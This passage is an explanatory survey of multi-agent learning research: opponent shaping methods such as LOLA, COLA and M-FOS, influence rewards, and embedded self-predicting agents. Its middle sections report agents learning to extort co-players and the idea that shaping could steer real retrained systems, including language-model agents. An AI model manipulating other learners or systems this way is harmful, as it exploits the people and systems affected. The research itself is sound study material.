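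This reward favours the leading answer less strongly than a vote, which gives that answer all the reward, but small differences still build up over training. An idealised version of the training raises the probability of each answer to some power k, then rescales the results to add up to one. When k is 35, the answer that began with 40% becomes about 100 times as likely as the one that began with 35%.

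Zeng and colleagues include a task in which a model estimates how likely it is to be right, and the estimate is scored against labels from existing datasets. A model that is right 40% of the time does best to report 40%. It can't improve its score by becoming more certain of a mistake, as it could if its own confidence were the only evidence that it was right.

The theoretical paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of models that train on their own judgements. It proves that the result of a single round depends heavily on the quality of the starting model, but that this dependence fades exponentially over repeated rounds. It attributes the method's success to the model becoming more internally stable and consistent. In the example with 40% and 35%, however, a model becomes equally stable and consistent whichever answer leads. Concluding that it also becomes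 more accurate requires assuming that its judgements tend to rank correct answers above wrong ones. This assumption fails on questions where the model gives its most common wrong answer more often than the correct one.

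## Learning that anticipates how other agents will learn

An agent that uses *opponent shaping* predicts how the next training step will change a *co-player*, another agent learning in the same game, and adjusts its own behaviour to influence that change. The prediction affects training as part of the reward that the agent tries to maximise, and is not scored for accuracy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning dynamics, although much of the research aims to make agents cooperate.

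### A forecast inside the update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total reward. A *naive learner* follows the gradient of V₁ as if θ₂ were going to stay the same. A LOLA agent instead maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is its forecast of agent 2's next step. The forecast assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, so Δθ₂ is a learning rate η times the slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂. If each agent has one parameter and the steps are small, agent 1 changes θ₁ by

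δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where δ is agent 1's own learning rate. The first part is the ordinary gradient, which improves agent 1's reward against the co-player as it is now. The second part is the shaping term. It multiplies what agent 1 would gain from a rise in θ₂ by the amount that a rise in θ₁ would add to agent 2's incentive to raise θ₂.

An earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, now known as LookAhead, makes the same forecast of agent 2's step but doesn't try to influence the step. It adapts to agent 2's predicted parameters as if there were a stop-gradient on Δθ₂. LOLA's update shapes agent 2's step but doesn't adapt to it.

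### One update in the ultimatum game

A small bargaining game, which Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, used in their experiments, has one parameter per player. A proposer divides $10 either fairly ($5 each) or unfairly ($8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder). The responder always accepts a fair offer but may reject an unfair one, in which case neither gets anything. If x is the probability of a fair offer and y the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one, the expected payoffs are

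proposer: 5x + 8(1 − x)y

responder: 5x + 2(1 − x)y.

Suppose x and y both start at 0.5, both learning rates are 0.1, and the responder uses LOLA.

1. The responder's ordinary gradient is 2(1 − x) = 1. Two dollars are better than nothing, so a naive responder would accept more often and raise y to 0.6.
2. The responder forecasts that the proposer will change x by 0.1 × (5 − 8y). The slope in brackets falls by 8 for each unit that y rises, because a proposer whose unfair offers succeed has less reason to be fair.
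3. The responder gains 5 − 2y = 4 for each unit that x rises.
4. The shaping term, before the responder's own learning rate, is 0.1 × 4 × (−8) = −3.2.
5. The sum is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, so y falls by 0.22 to 0.28.

If the proposer then takes a naive step, it makes fair offers 77.6% of the time and the responder's expected payoff is $4.01. If the responder had raised y to 0.6 instead, the proposer would make fair offers 52% of the time and the responder's expected payoff would be $3.18. The LOLA responder rejects offers that would earn it money because rejections teach the proposer to make fair offers.

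A proposer that used LOLA would put the same kind of pressure on the responder. Its ordinary gradient is +1, towards fair offers, but its shaping term is −0.8, because the responder learns to accept unfair offers when they are frequent.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues' main test was the prisoner's dilemma. The two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In a single round, a player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Neither player can change the other's incentive to defect, so the shaping term is zero.

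In the repeated game, a player can respond to the co-player's last move. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after the co-player cooperates and b after it defects. Cooperating lowers the co-player's reward by 1 now but raises its reward in the next round by 2(a − b) on average. In the experiments, a reward one round later is worth 0.96 times as much, so cooperating benefits the co-player if a − b is above about 0.52. Agent 1 can therefore teach a naive co-player to cooperate by widening this gap. The gap is widest under *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

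Each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, the LOLA average fell to −1.17.

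A separate comparison paired different learning rules. The table gives the average reward of the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning does, whether the co-player is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. A naive learner also does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, getting −1.54 instead of −1.99, though the LOLA agent gets more. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, does no better than LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence against an arms race of ever deeper forecasts, but left open whether a broader search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

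LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This figure fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's parameters from observed moves.

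### When both agents assume the other is naive

A LOLA agent tries to influence its co-player's learning but doesn't account for the co-player doing the same, so its forecast is wrong whenever the co-player also uses LOLA. In the ultimatum game, a LOLA responder forecasts that the proposer will raise x by 0.10, but a LOLA proposer raises it by only 0.02. The proposer forecasts that the responder will raise y by 0.10, but the responder lowers it by 0.22.

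In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) called the resulting behaviour "arrogant". In their example, the tandem game, two players each choose a number, and each player's loss is s² minus twice their own number, where s is the sum of the two numbers. Naive learners settle at s = 1. A LOLA agent predicts that if it raises its number, the other will lower theirs, which would reduce its own loss. With learning rates of 0.1, the ordinary gradient is 2 − 2s and the shaping term is 0.4s, so the two cancel at s = 1.25. If the players choose equal numbers, each then has a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.

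The harm can be much greater in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each receives a payoff of −100 if they crash. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) report in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Each tended to drive straight to make the other swerve. Willi and colleagues also saw LOLA agents crash, but not when the agents used the exact LOLA objective with a high *look-ahead rate*, the learning rate that each assumes for the other. The false assumption may therefore not be the only cause of the crashes.

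Stable Opponent Shaping, one of several attempts to repair LOLA, blends it with LookAhead. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to an equilibrium when it starts close enough to one. Their blend keeps this guarantee and did at least as well as LOLA in their experiments, but each agent still treats the other as naive.

A more direct fix is to raise the order of the forecast. Second-order LOLA assumes a LOLA co-player, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order one, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that if the updates converge as the order rises, then under mild conditions the limit is *consistent*, meaning that each agent's update is the right gradient step given the update the other actually makes. This limit is a fixed point for learning rules, and it avoids part of the problem of agents predicting each other endlessly. But the updates don't always converge. In the tandem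 game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, Willi and colleagues' measure of inconsistency fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order. With a rate of 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072.

The paper's own method, COLA, searches directly for consistent updates by training two neural networks, one for each agent, to output them. It penalises any mismatch between an agent's update and the correct step given the other agent's update. COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached fair offers in the ultimatum game at a high look-ahead rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the best total reward at a high rate, though its policy was noisier than tit-for-tat. At a low rate it learned to defect, as the other methods did. COLA also needs access to both agents' parameters and payoffs, which separate developers would rarely share.

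Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can still be arrogant and move agents away from a stable outcome, contrary to what earlier researchers had suspected. In the tandem game with a rate of 0.1, one consistent pair of updates settles at a sum of about 1.17, which is better than LOLA's 1.25 but still above the 1 that naive learners reach. Each agent now predicts the other correctly but keeps pushing, because pushing does influence the other.

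### Learning to shape by trial and error

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, drops the explicit forecast. It treats a whole game as a single move in a larger game:

1. Both agents play an episode of the original game.
2. The co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. M-FOS observes the policies, or the recent play, and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
4. After many episodes, 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, training reinforces the choices that led to a high total reward.

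M-FOS learns from experience how a co-player changes, so it doesn't have to know the co-player's learning rule. It also plans further ahead than LOLA, which looks ahead only one step. M-FOS deliberately uses the same kind of training on total reward that makes a forecaster less myopic.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that M-FOS gives too little weight to its influence on future episodes. Learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and then update once on all of them. A move in one game therefore affects the co-player's behaviour in every later game.

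For example, suppose that cooperating in one of 100 parallel games lowers an agent's reward by 1, but makes the co-player slightly more cooperative, which raises the agent's reward by 0.02 in each of the next 100 games. The agent gains 2 in total, more than it loses. A method that follows each game separately would count a gain of only 0.02 and discourage cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues' policy gradient adds up the later rewards across the whole batch. It is unbiased and does not require knowledge of the co-player's policy or learning rule. They report that agents trained this way learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including one that requires coordinated sequences of actions.

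A 2025 method by Duque and colleagues, Advantage Alignment, reduces shaping to a change in how an agent values its actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the agent's average action in that situation. For two agents, the modified advantage is

own advantage now + βγ × (own past advantages, discounted) × (co-player's advantage now),

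where β sets the strength of shaping and γ is the discount factor. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and an action costs the agent 1 but is worth 3 to the co-player. If recent play has gone well for the agent, with past advantages totalling 2, the action's value is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2. If they total −2, its value is −4. The agent thus rewards a co-player after good treatment and withholds help after bad treatment. The method works with more than two agents and when agents see only part of their environment.

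### Cooperation or extortion

An agent can teach its co-player to cooperate without being generous to it. Suppose agent 1 cooperates 60% of the time after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. The gap between these two probabilities is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.52, so the co-player does best by always cooperating. It then gets an average of −3 + 2 × 0.6 = −1.8 per round, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection, while agent 1 gets −0.6. If agent 1 played tit-for-tat instead, both would get −1.

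This is an example of *zero-determinant extortion*, a family of strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012. For every point the co-player gains over mutual defection, agent 1 gains seven. The co-player could refuse to cooperate until the terms improved, but a naive learner treats agent 1's policy as fixed, so it does not account for this option.

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS learns to exploit co-players in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained it with two optimisers, PPO (a policy-gradient method) and a genetic algorithm, and their main results come from whichever did better.

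| Shaper | Co-player | Shaper's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS, PPO | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | Naive learner | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| M-FOS, PPO | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS, PPO | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

In the second row, the naive learner does worse than if it had always defected. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between extortion and defection. The learner updates in small steps, so it always adapts too late. This alternation would not work against a co-player that immediately played its best response to each new policy, but M-FOS extorted such a co-player too and averaged −0.71.

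The results against LOLA qualify Foerster and colleagues' evidence that it is hard to exploit. The genetic algorithm found a strategy that exploits LOLA, but PPO did not, and ended in near-equal cooperation with it.

M-FOS agents cooperated with each other, mostly through tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues trained the agents against naive learners first and then against each other more and more often. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training M-FOS against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other leads to reciprocity. Scores in the Coin Game fit this pattern. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, but one paired with an ordinary PPO learner scored 44.26 while the learner scored −24.62.

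An agent's reward can thus favour either outcome, depending largely on whether its co-player can resist. This matters outside games because many deployed systems retrain on recent data, much as naive learners do. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could shape trading models, recommendation systems and any other system trained on real-world data.

Some evidence suggests that language models can do this too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts model-free shaping to language models by giving them the necessary information in structured prompts. The paper tests whether one agent can gain at another's expense and whether it can encourage cooperation, and reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone.

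### Paying agents for influence

LOLA and its successors seek influence only because it raises their reward in the game. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward influence itself. An agent k receives α times its game reward plus β times an influence reward c, where

c = sum over other agents j of KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s)].

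The first distribution predicts agent j's action in situation s, given agent k's action. The second averages these predictions over every action agent k might have taken, weighted by each action's probability. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the first is from the second. Influence here means changing agent j's immediate actions, not its parameters.

Suppose agent k moves or stays still with equal probability. Agent j goes north 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if k stays, so it goes north 50% of the time overall. If k moves, its influence reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero. It would also be zero if k always moved, because there would be no alternative to compare. On average, the reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, the same quantity that honest participants earn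 on average in Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction.

Jaques and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
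|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent's own model | 392 | 588 |

Every influence method beat ordinary learning in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both. In one Cleanup run, an influential agent moved only when it was chasing an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

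The last method in the table makes the training signal depend on the agent's own predictions. Each agent learns to predict the others' next actions, then uses those predictions to estimate what they would have done if it had acted differently. The agents learn to predict from observed play, which doesn't include what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at that moment. An agent could therefore receive a reward for influence it doesn't have. To limit such errors, Jaques and colleagues gave the reward only when the other agent was in view.

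The formula also rewards influence whether it helps or harms the other agent. In a test where one agent could free another from a box, it did so in 88% of episodes when trained with the influence reward and in none under ordinary training. But an agent could also influence another by blocking its path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be non-cooperative, and argue that messages are safer because a listener trained only on game rewards can learn to ignore unhelpful ones. In their experiments, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to get higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They caution that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a speaker that lies loses its influence.

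## Agents that predict themselves as well as others

A LOLA agent treats its co-player as a naive learner. If both agents forecast each other, each forecast must account for the other agent's forecast. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to cooperate. Ann's prediction of Ben depends on what Ben expects her to do, which depends on what Ben thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. If both agents stop at the same fixed depth, each assumes the other reasons less deeply than it really does.

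The alternative is to look for forecasts that are consistent with each other. Ann then also has to predict herself, because Ben's behaviour depends on what he expects from her. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of agents that predict themselves in this way. They call these agents *embedded* because each one treats itself as part of the world it predicts. The usual *decoupled* agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own policy as outside that world.

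### Beliefs about whole universes

At each step, an agent acts and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. A *universe* is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It therefore combines a policy for the agent with an environment, which may contain other agents. An embedded agent starts with a prior probability for each universe and repeats three steps:

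1. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward, using its forecasts of what would follow each action.
2. It acts and receives a percept.
3. It updates the probability of every universe by Bayes' rule, using both the action and the percept as evidence.

A decoupled agent uses only the percept as evidence about its environment. For example, an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent might consider four universes, in each of which both players always make the same move.

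| Agent's move | Co-player's move | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 40% |
| Defect | Defect | 40% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 10% |

The agent's move doesn't affect the co-player's in any of these universes. But if the agent cooperates, it can rule out the two universes in which it defects. Of the other two, the one where the co-player cooperates had a probability of 40% and the one where the co-player defects had 10%, so the agent now puts the chance that the co-player cooperates at 80%. If the agent defects, it puts that chance at 20%. A decoupled agent would put it at 50% either way.

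Linking the two moves improves predictions if the players are alike. In the universe where both players cooperate, the embedded agent's total log score is 0.92 below that of a predictor who knew the universe from the start, while the decoupled agent's is 1.39 below. If the agent cooperates and the co-player defects, the embedded agent does worse, falling 2.30 short. Meulemans and colleagues expect similarity to be common because agents may share an origin, like two copies of an AI model, or may have found similar solutions to the same problem.

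### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, which the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1979, the co-player is an exact copy of the agent. More generally, suppose the co-player matches the agent's move with probability a, whichever move that is. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3 × a + 0 × (1 − a) = 3a

defect: 1 × a + 5 × (1 − a) = 5 − 4a.

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 7a is greater than 5, so when a exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

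| Chance that the co-player matches | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 71.4% | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

*Evidential decision theory* uses this calculation. It recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it uses the same probability q that the co-player cooperates, whichever action the agent takes. Defecting is then worth 1 + 4q, which is always more than the 3q from cooperating, even against an exact copy.

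The best argument for the causal view is that the agent can't affect its copy's move. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the copy defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Philosophers often compare this with an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Deciding not to smoke would be evidence that a person doesn't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove the lesion if they did.

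The best argument for the evidential view is that two evidential copies get 3 each while two causal copies get 1 each, and both kinds of agent can foresee this. A causal reasoner can answer that the game rewards being a certain kind of agent rather than making a certain choice. But before being copied, the same reasoner would want both copies to be cooperators.

Evidential theorists often reply to the smoking case that people can already feel the desire to smoke, so their decision gives them no further evidence about the lesion. The same point limits the argument for cooperating with a copy, because an agent's choice is evidence about its copy only while the agent is uncertain what their shared program will do. Suppose both copies run a program that cooperates at random 80% of the time, and the agent knows this. Its own move then gives it no evidence about the other's, so cooperating has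 an expected value of 2.4 and defecting 4.2.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a third view, that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Exact copies compute the same function and so make the same choice, which makes cooperation better. Meulemans and colleagues consider this view hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. They use evidential theory because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities. The fit with current models makes the theory convenient but doesn't show that evidential reasoning is rational.

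### Self-AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a program could produce, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and plans its actions to maximise total expected reward. Nobody can run it, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a gold standard for practical programs to aim at.

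*Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It learns a model of its own policy from its past actions. It then estimates the total reward it would get from taking each possible next action and behaving afterwards as the self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

This procedure plans only one step ahead, but it can come to have the effect of planning further. At first, the self-model predicts unplanned behaviour, so the agent improves only its next move. Once the self-model has learned to predict these improved moves, the agent evaluates its next move on the basis that later moves will also be planned one step ahead. Choosing the best next move then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the same process can add further steps.

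Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behaviour under certain conditions. For example, the policies it considers as descriptions of itself must include the one it follows. Catt and colleagues leave open whether any suitable set of policies meets this condition. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn about its environment.

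Self-AIXI is still decoupled because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine Self-AIXI's short-range planning with beliefs about whole universes. The resulting agent predicts its own future learning and that of other agents. Unlike LOLA, it can learn how its co-players change instead of having to assume a learning rule for them.

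### A grain of truth

An agent's forecasts are sure to become accurate only if its prior gives the actual universe some probability. The economists Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth* in 1993. If the prior probability is one in a thousand, the agent's expected total log score stays within ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 of the score of a predictor who knew the truth, however long the sequence runs, so its errors must shrink. The result doesn't require the world to stay the same, so it still applies when other agents are learning.

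The condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a list of three strategies the other might use: always cooperate, always defect, or copy the other's last move. Ann's best plan may be to test Ben and then adapt, which is not on Ben's list. If Ben adds it, his own best plan might change. Ann would then have to add his new plan to her list, which might change her best plan again. They need a fixed point, a pair of lists that already contain the best plans of agents who use those lists. AIXI has the same problem. It is too hard to compute to appear in any of the environments it considers, so it assigns zero probability to a world that contains another AIXI.

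*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, solve this problem in theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, and then do the opposite. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so its probability is exactly 50% and a random answer is allowed.

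Randomness would also help in the earlier example of a regulator who closes a bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is 50% or more. No forecast was accurate under that rule, but if the regulator closed the bank only 40% of the time when the forecast was exactly 50%, the chance of a run would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 80% = 50%.

Agents with access to such an oracle can reason about all programs that use it, including themselves. Leike and colleagues used this in 2016 to give decoupled agents like AIXI a grain of truth about each other. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the method to Self-AIXI and notes that one definition of an action's value would make Self-AIXI reason causally rather than evidentially.

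Meulemans and colleagues also construct another oracle that answers questions only about the predictor the agents use. Unlike a reflective oracle, which assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, this oracle leaves those programs out. But all the agents must share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Embedded equilibria

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agents do. Agents may disagree about the consequences of actions that nobody takes. An *embedded equilibrium* rules out this disagreement by requiring all agents to use the same commonly known assumptions about how the others would behave if one agent acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one assuming that the others' policies would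 stay the same.

Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium. Suppose each twin assigns a 99% probability to mutual cooperation and 1% to mutual defection. Each is then certain that the other will make the same choice it does, so it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1. This remains true as the 1% shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the twins' beliefs match their behaviour. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a twin that defected while the other's policy stayed the same would get 5.

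Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium under these conditions:

- The agents repeat the same game forever, see each other's actions and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent follows the best policy given its beliefs.
- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth and gives every possible history some probability.

For any small number ε, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, every agent's forecast of every future event is off by at most ε. If all the agents share the same model of the universe, their behaviour comes equally close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

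The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In one example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents repeat a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and care only about the current round. Each agent believes the co-player is either an exact copy or has an independently drawn policy. With these payoffs, cooperating is better when the chance of a copy exceeds 50%.

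Suppose each agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the other being its copy. Suppose also that 2% of independent policies would defect forever against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting would stop each round. The probability of a copy rises to 44% after three rounds of mutual defection and to 58% after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If 20% of independent policies would defect forever, the probability never rises above 36% and the agents never cooperate.

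The outcome therefore depends heavily on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a strong prior belief that the other agent is a copy, because describing one policy that two agents share takes about half as much information as describing two policies. This makes a copy more likely than any single alternative, but there are many alternatives, and their combined probability could still be substantial.

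A decoupled agent can also cooperate with its twin if it must learn how its environment works. It may come to believe that the environment copies its moves, and it then cooperates as an embedded agent would. Its belief that its move causes its twin's is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it.

### False beliefs that nothing tests

Like an untested conditional forecast, a false belief can persist indefinitely if it stops the agent from taking the action that would refute it. Such beliefs can sustain cooperation. An agent that believes its co-player would answer defection with defection may keep cooperating, and so never learn that the co-player always cooperates and that defecting would bring a payoff of 5.

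Meulemans and colleagues show how serious this problem is when agents are also unsure about their environment and rewards. They prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium, so even terrible behaviour can be an equilibrium. The convergence result for these more general settings is correspondingly weak, because it guarantees accurate forecasts only of what agents will experience under their current policies.

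An agent can also be wrong about itself. Suppose a Self-AIXI agent can either take $1 or press a button that gives it access to a second button, which pays $10. The agent would certainly press the second button if it could. But it has never been in that situation, and its self-model assigns only a 5% probability to pressing it. The agent therefore values the first button at 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 and takes the $1. Because it never reaches the second button, it never gets the experience that would correct its self-model.

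Catt and colleagues' proof avoids this problem with an extra assumption. The expected loss from following the self-model instead of planning perfectly must not be much greater after an action the agent wouldn't normally take than after one it would. In the button example, this loss is $9.50 after pressing the first button and zero after taking the $1. Meulemans and colleagues show that the assumption fails for priors over all programs, such as AIXI's. They prove convergence without it for an agent that plans further and further ahead. An agent that planned two steps ahead would find the $10, but more planning wouldn't help an agent that wrongly believed the second button paid nothing.

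That agent would have to explore. *Thompson sampling*, for example, picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. An agent that gave a 10% probability to the second button paying $10 would sometimes press both. Agents with broad priors already explore somewhat when the information seems worth what they give up to get it, but often not enough if they expect a catastrophe. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling for embedded agents to future work.

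### Choosing among self-confirming beliefs

Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", also starts from beliefs that help to make themselves true. The agent begins with a function from its possible beliefs to what would happen if it held them, much like a reaction function. It must choose a fixed point, meaning beliefs that are accurate when the agent holds them, and it chooses the one with the best expected result. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, it would choose 10%.

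Demski suggests that all actions could work this way. If a robot's motor turned on whenever the robot was confident that it would, the robot could move by choosing what to believe. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly suggests that an agent that models its own reasoning well enough to predict its next action has in effect made a decision.

It is hard to learn which fixed points exist. Suppose the newspaper publishes a 90% chance of a bank run and considers the hypothesis that any forecast leads to a probability halfway between that forecast and 90%. A forecast of 10% would then lead to a 50% chance of a run, so 10% would not be a fixed point. This hypothesis is false, but it matches the true reaction function at 90%, so publishing 90% can't reveal the error. The newspaper might never learn that 10% is also a fixed point.

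Demski thinks an agent can probably learn the fixed points that attract nearby forecasts, such as 10% and 90% in this example. If the market of hypotheses settles close to such a point, outcomes fall even closer to it, which rewards the hypotheses that pushed the forecast toward it. Hypotheses that push the forecast toward a fixed point that repels nearby forecasts, such as 60%, get no such reward. Demski considers this a serious limitation because the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

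A later review of the post disagrees, arguing that choosing only among attracting points does little harm. In its sketch, which is not a general proof, an agent observes two systems, one that it controls and one that behaves like a fair coin. The agent can learn which system it controls if the fixed points attract, but not if they repel.

One proposed remedy is to bias forecasts towards good outcomes. For example, a news network might publish a probability of a bank run that is 10% lower than its honest forecast, to counteract the runs its reports cause. Demski objects that such numbers are no longer accurate probabilities and that viewers might add the 10% back.

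FixDT can also recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if an agent believes that its co-player's chance of cooperating is tied to its own. Demski knew of no proof that agents would learn to cooperate on this basis. Meulemans and colleagues' repeated game is a limited example in which they do, provided they start with a strong enough belief that the co-player is a copy of themselves.

### Dependency and similarity

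Embedded equilibria build on the *dependency equilibria* of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given that the player takes it. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such distribution assigns a probability of 5/14 each to mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and 1/7 to each of the two mismatches. The players' moves then match with a probability of 5/7, so cooperating and defecting both have an expected payoff of about 2.14.

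Spohn defends these equilibria as rational, using a theory that allows causal links between the players' decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues add beliefs, learning and convergence, but in their repeated games the players choose independently once the history is fixed. Beliefs in their exact equilibria must match what the players actually do, so these equilibria can't include the correlated mixture above, and players can believe that their choices are dependent only for actions that never occur.

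Other research gives agents direct information about how similar they are. Early proposals let agents read each other's source code. In a separate 2024 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues instead gave agents a single number that measured their similarity. Two agents might each cooperate only if this number is high enough. If one of them switched to always defecting, the number would fall and the other would defect too, reducing the first agent's payoff from 3 to 1. Even a causal reasoner therefore has a reason to choose a cooperative policy, because its choice affects the number the other agent sees. Embedded agents have to infer similarity from their history, and a wrong inference could lead them to cooperate with an agent that exploits them.

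### Ideal agents and language models

Meulemans and colleagues present embedded agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained models behind chatbots. A foundation model predicts a single sequence containing both its own outputs and what it receives in return, much as an embedded agent predicts actions and percepts. They also criticise current training methods, which usually use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, and not to anticipate how other agents will change.

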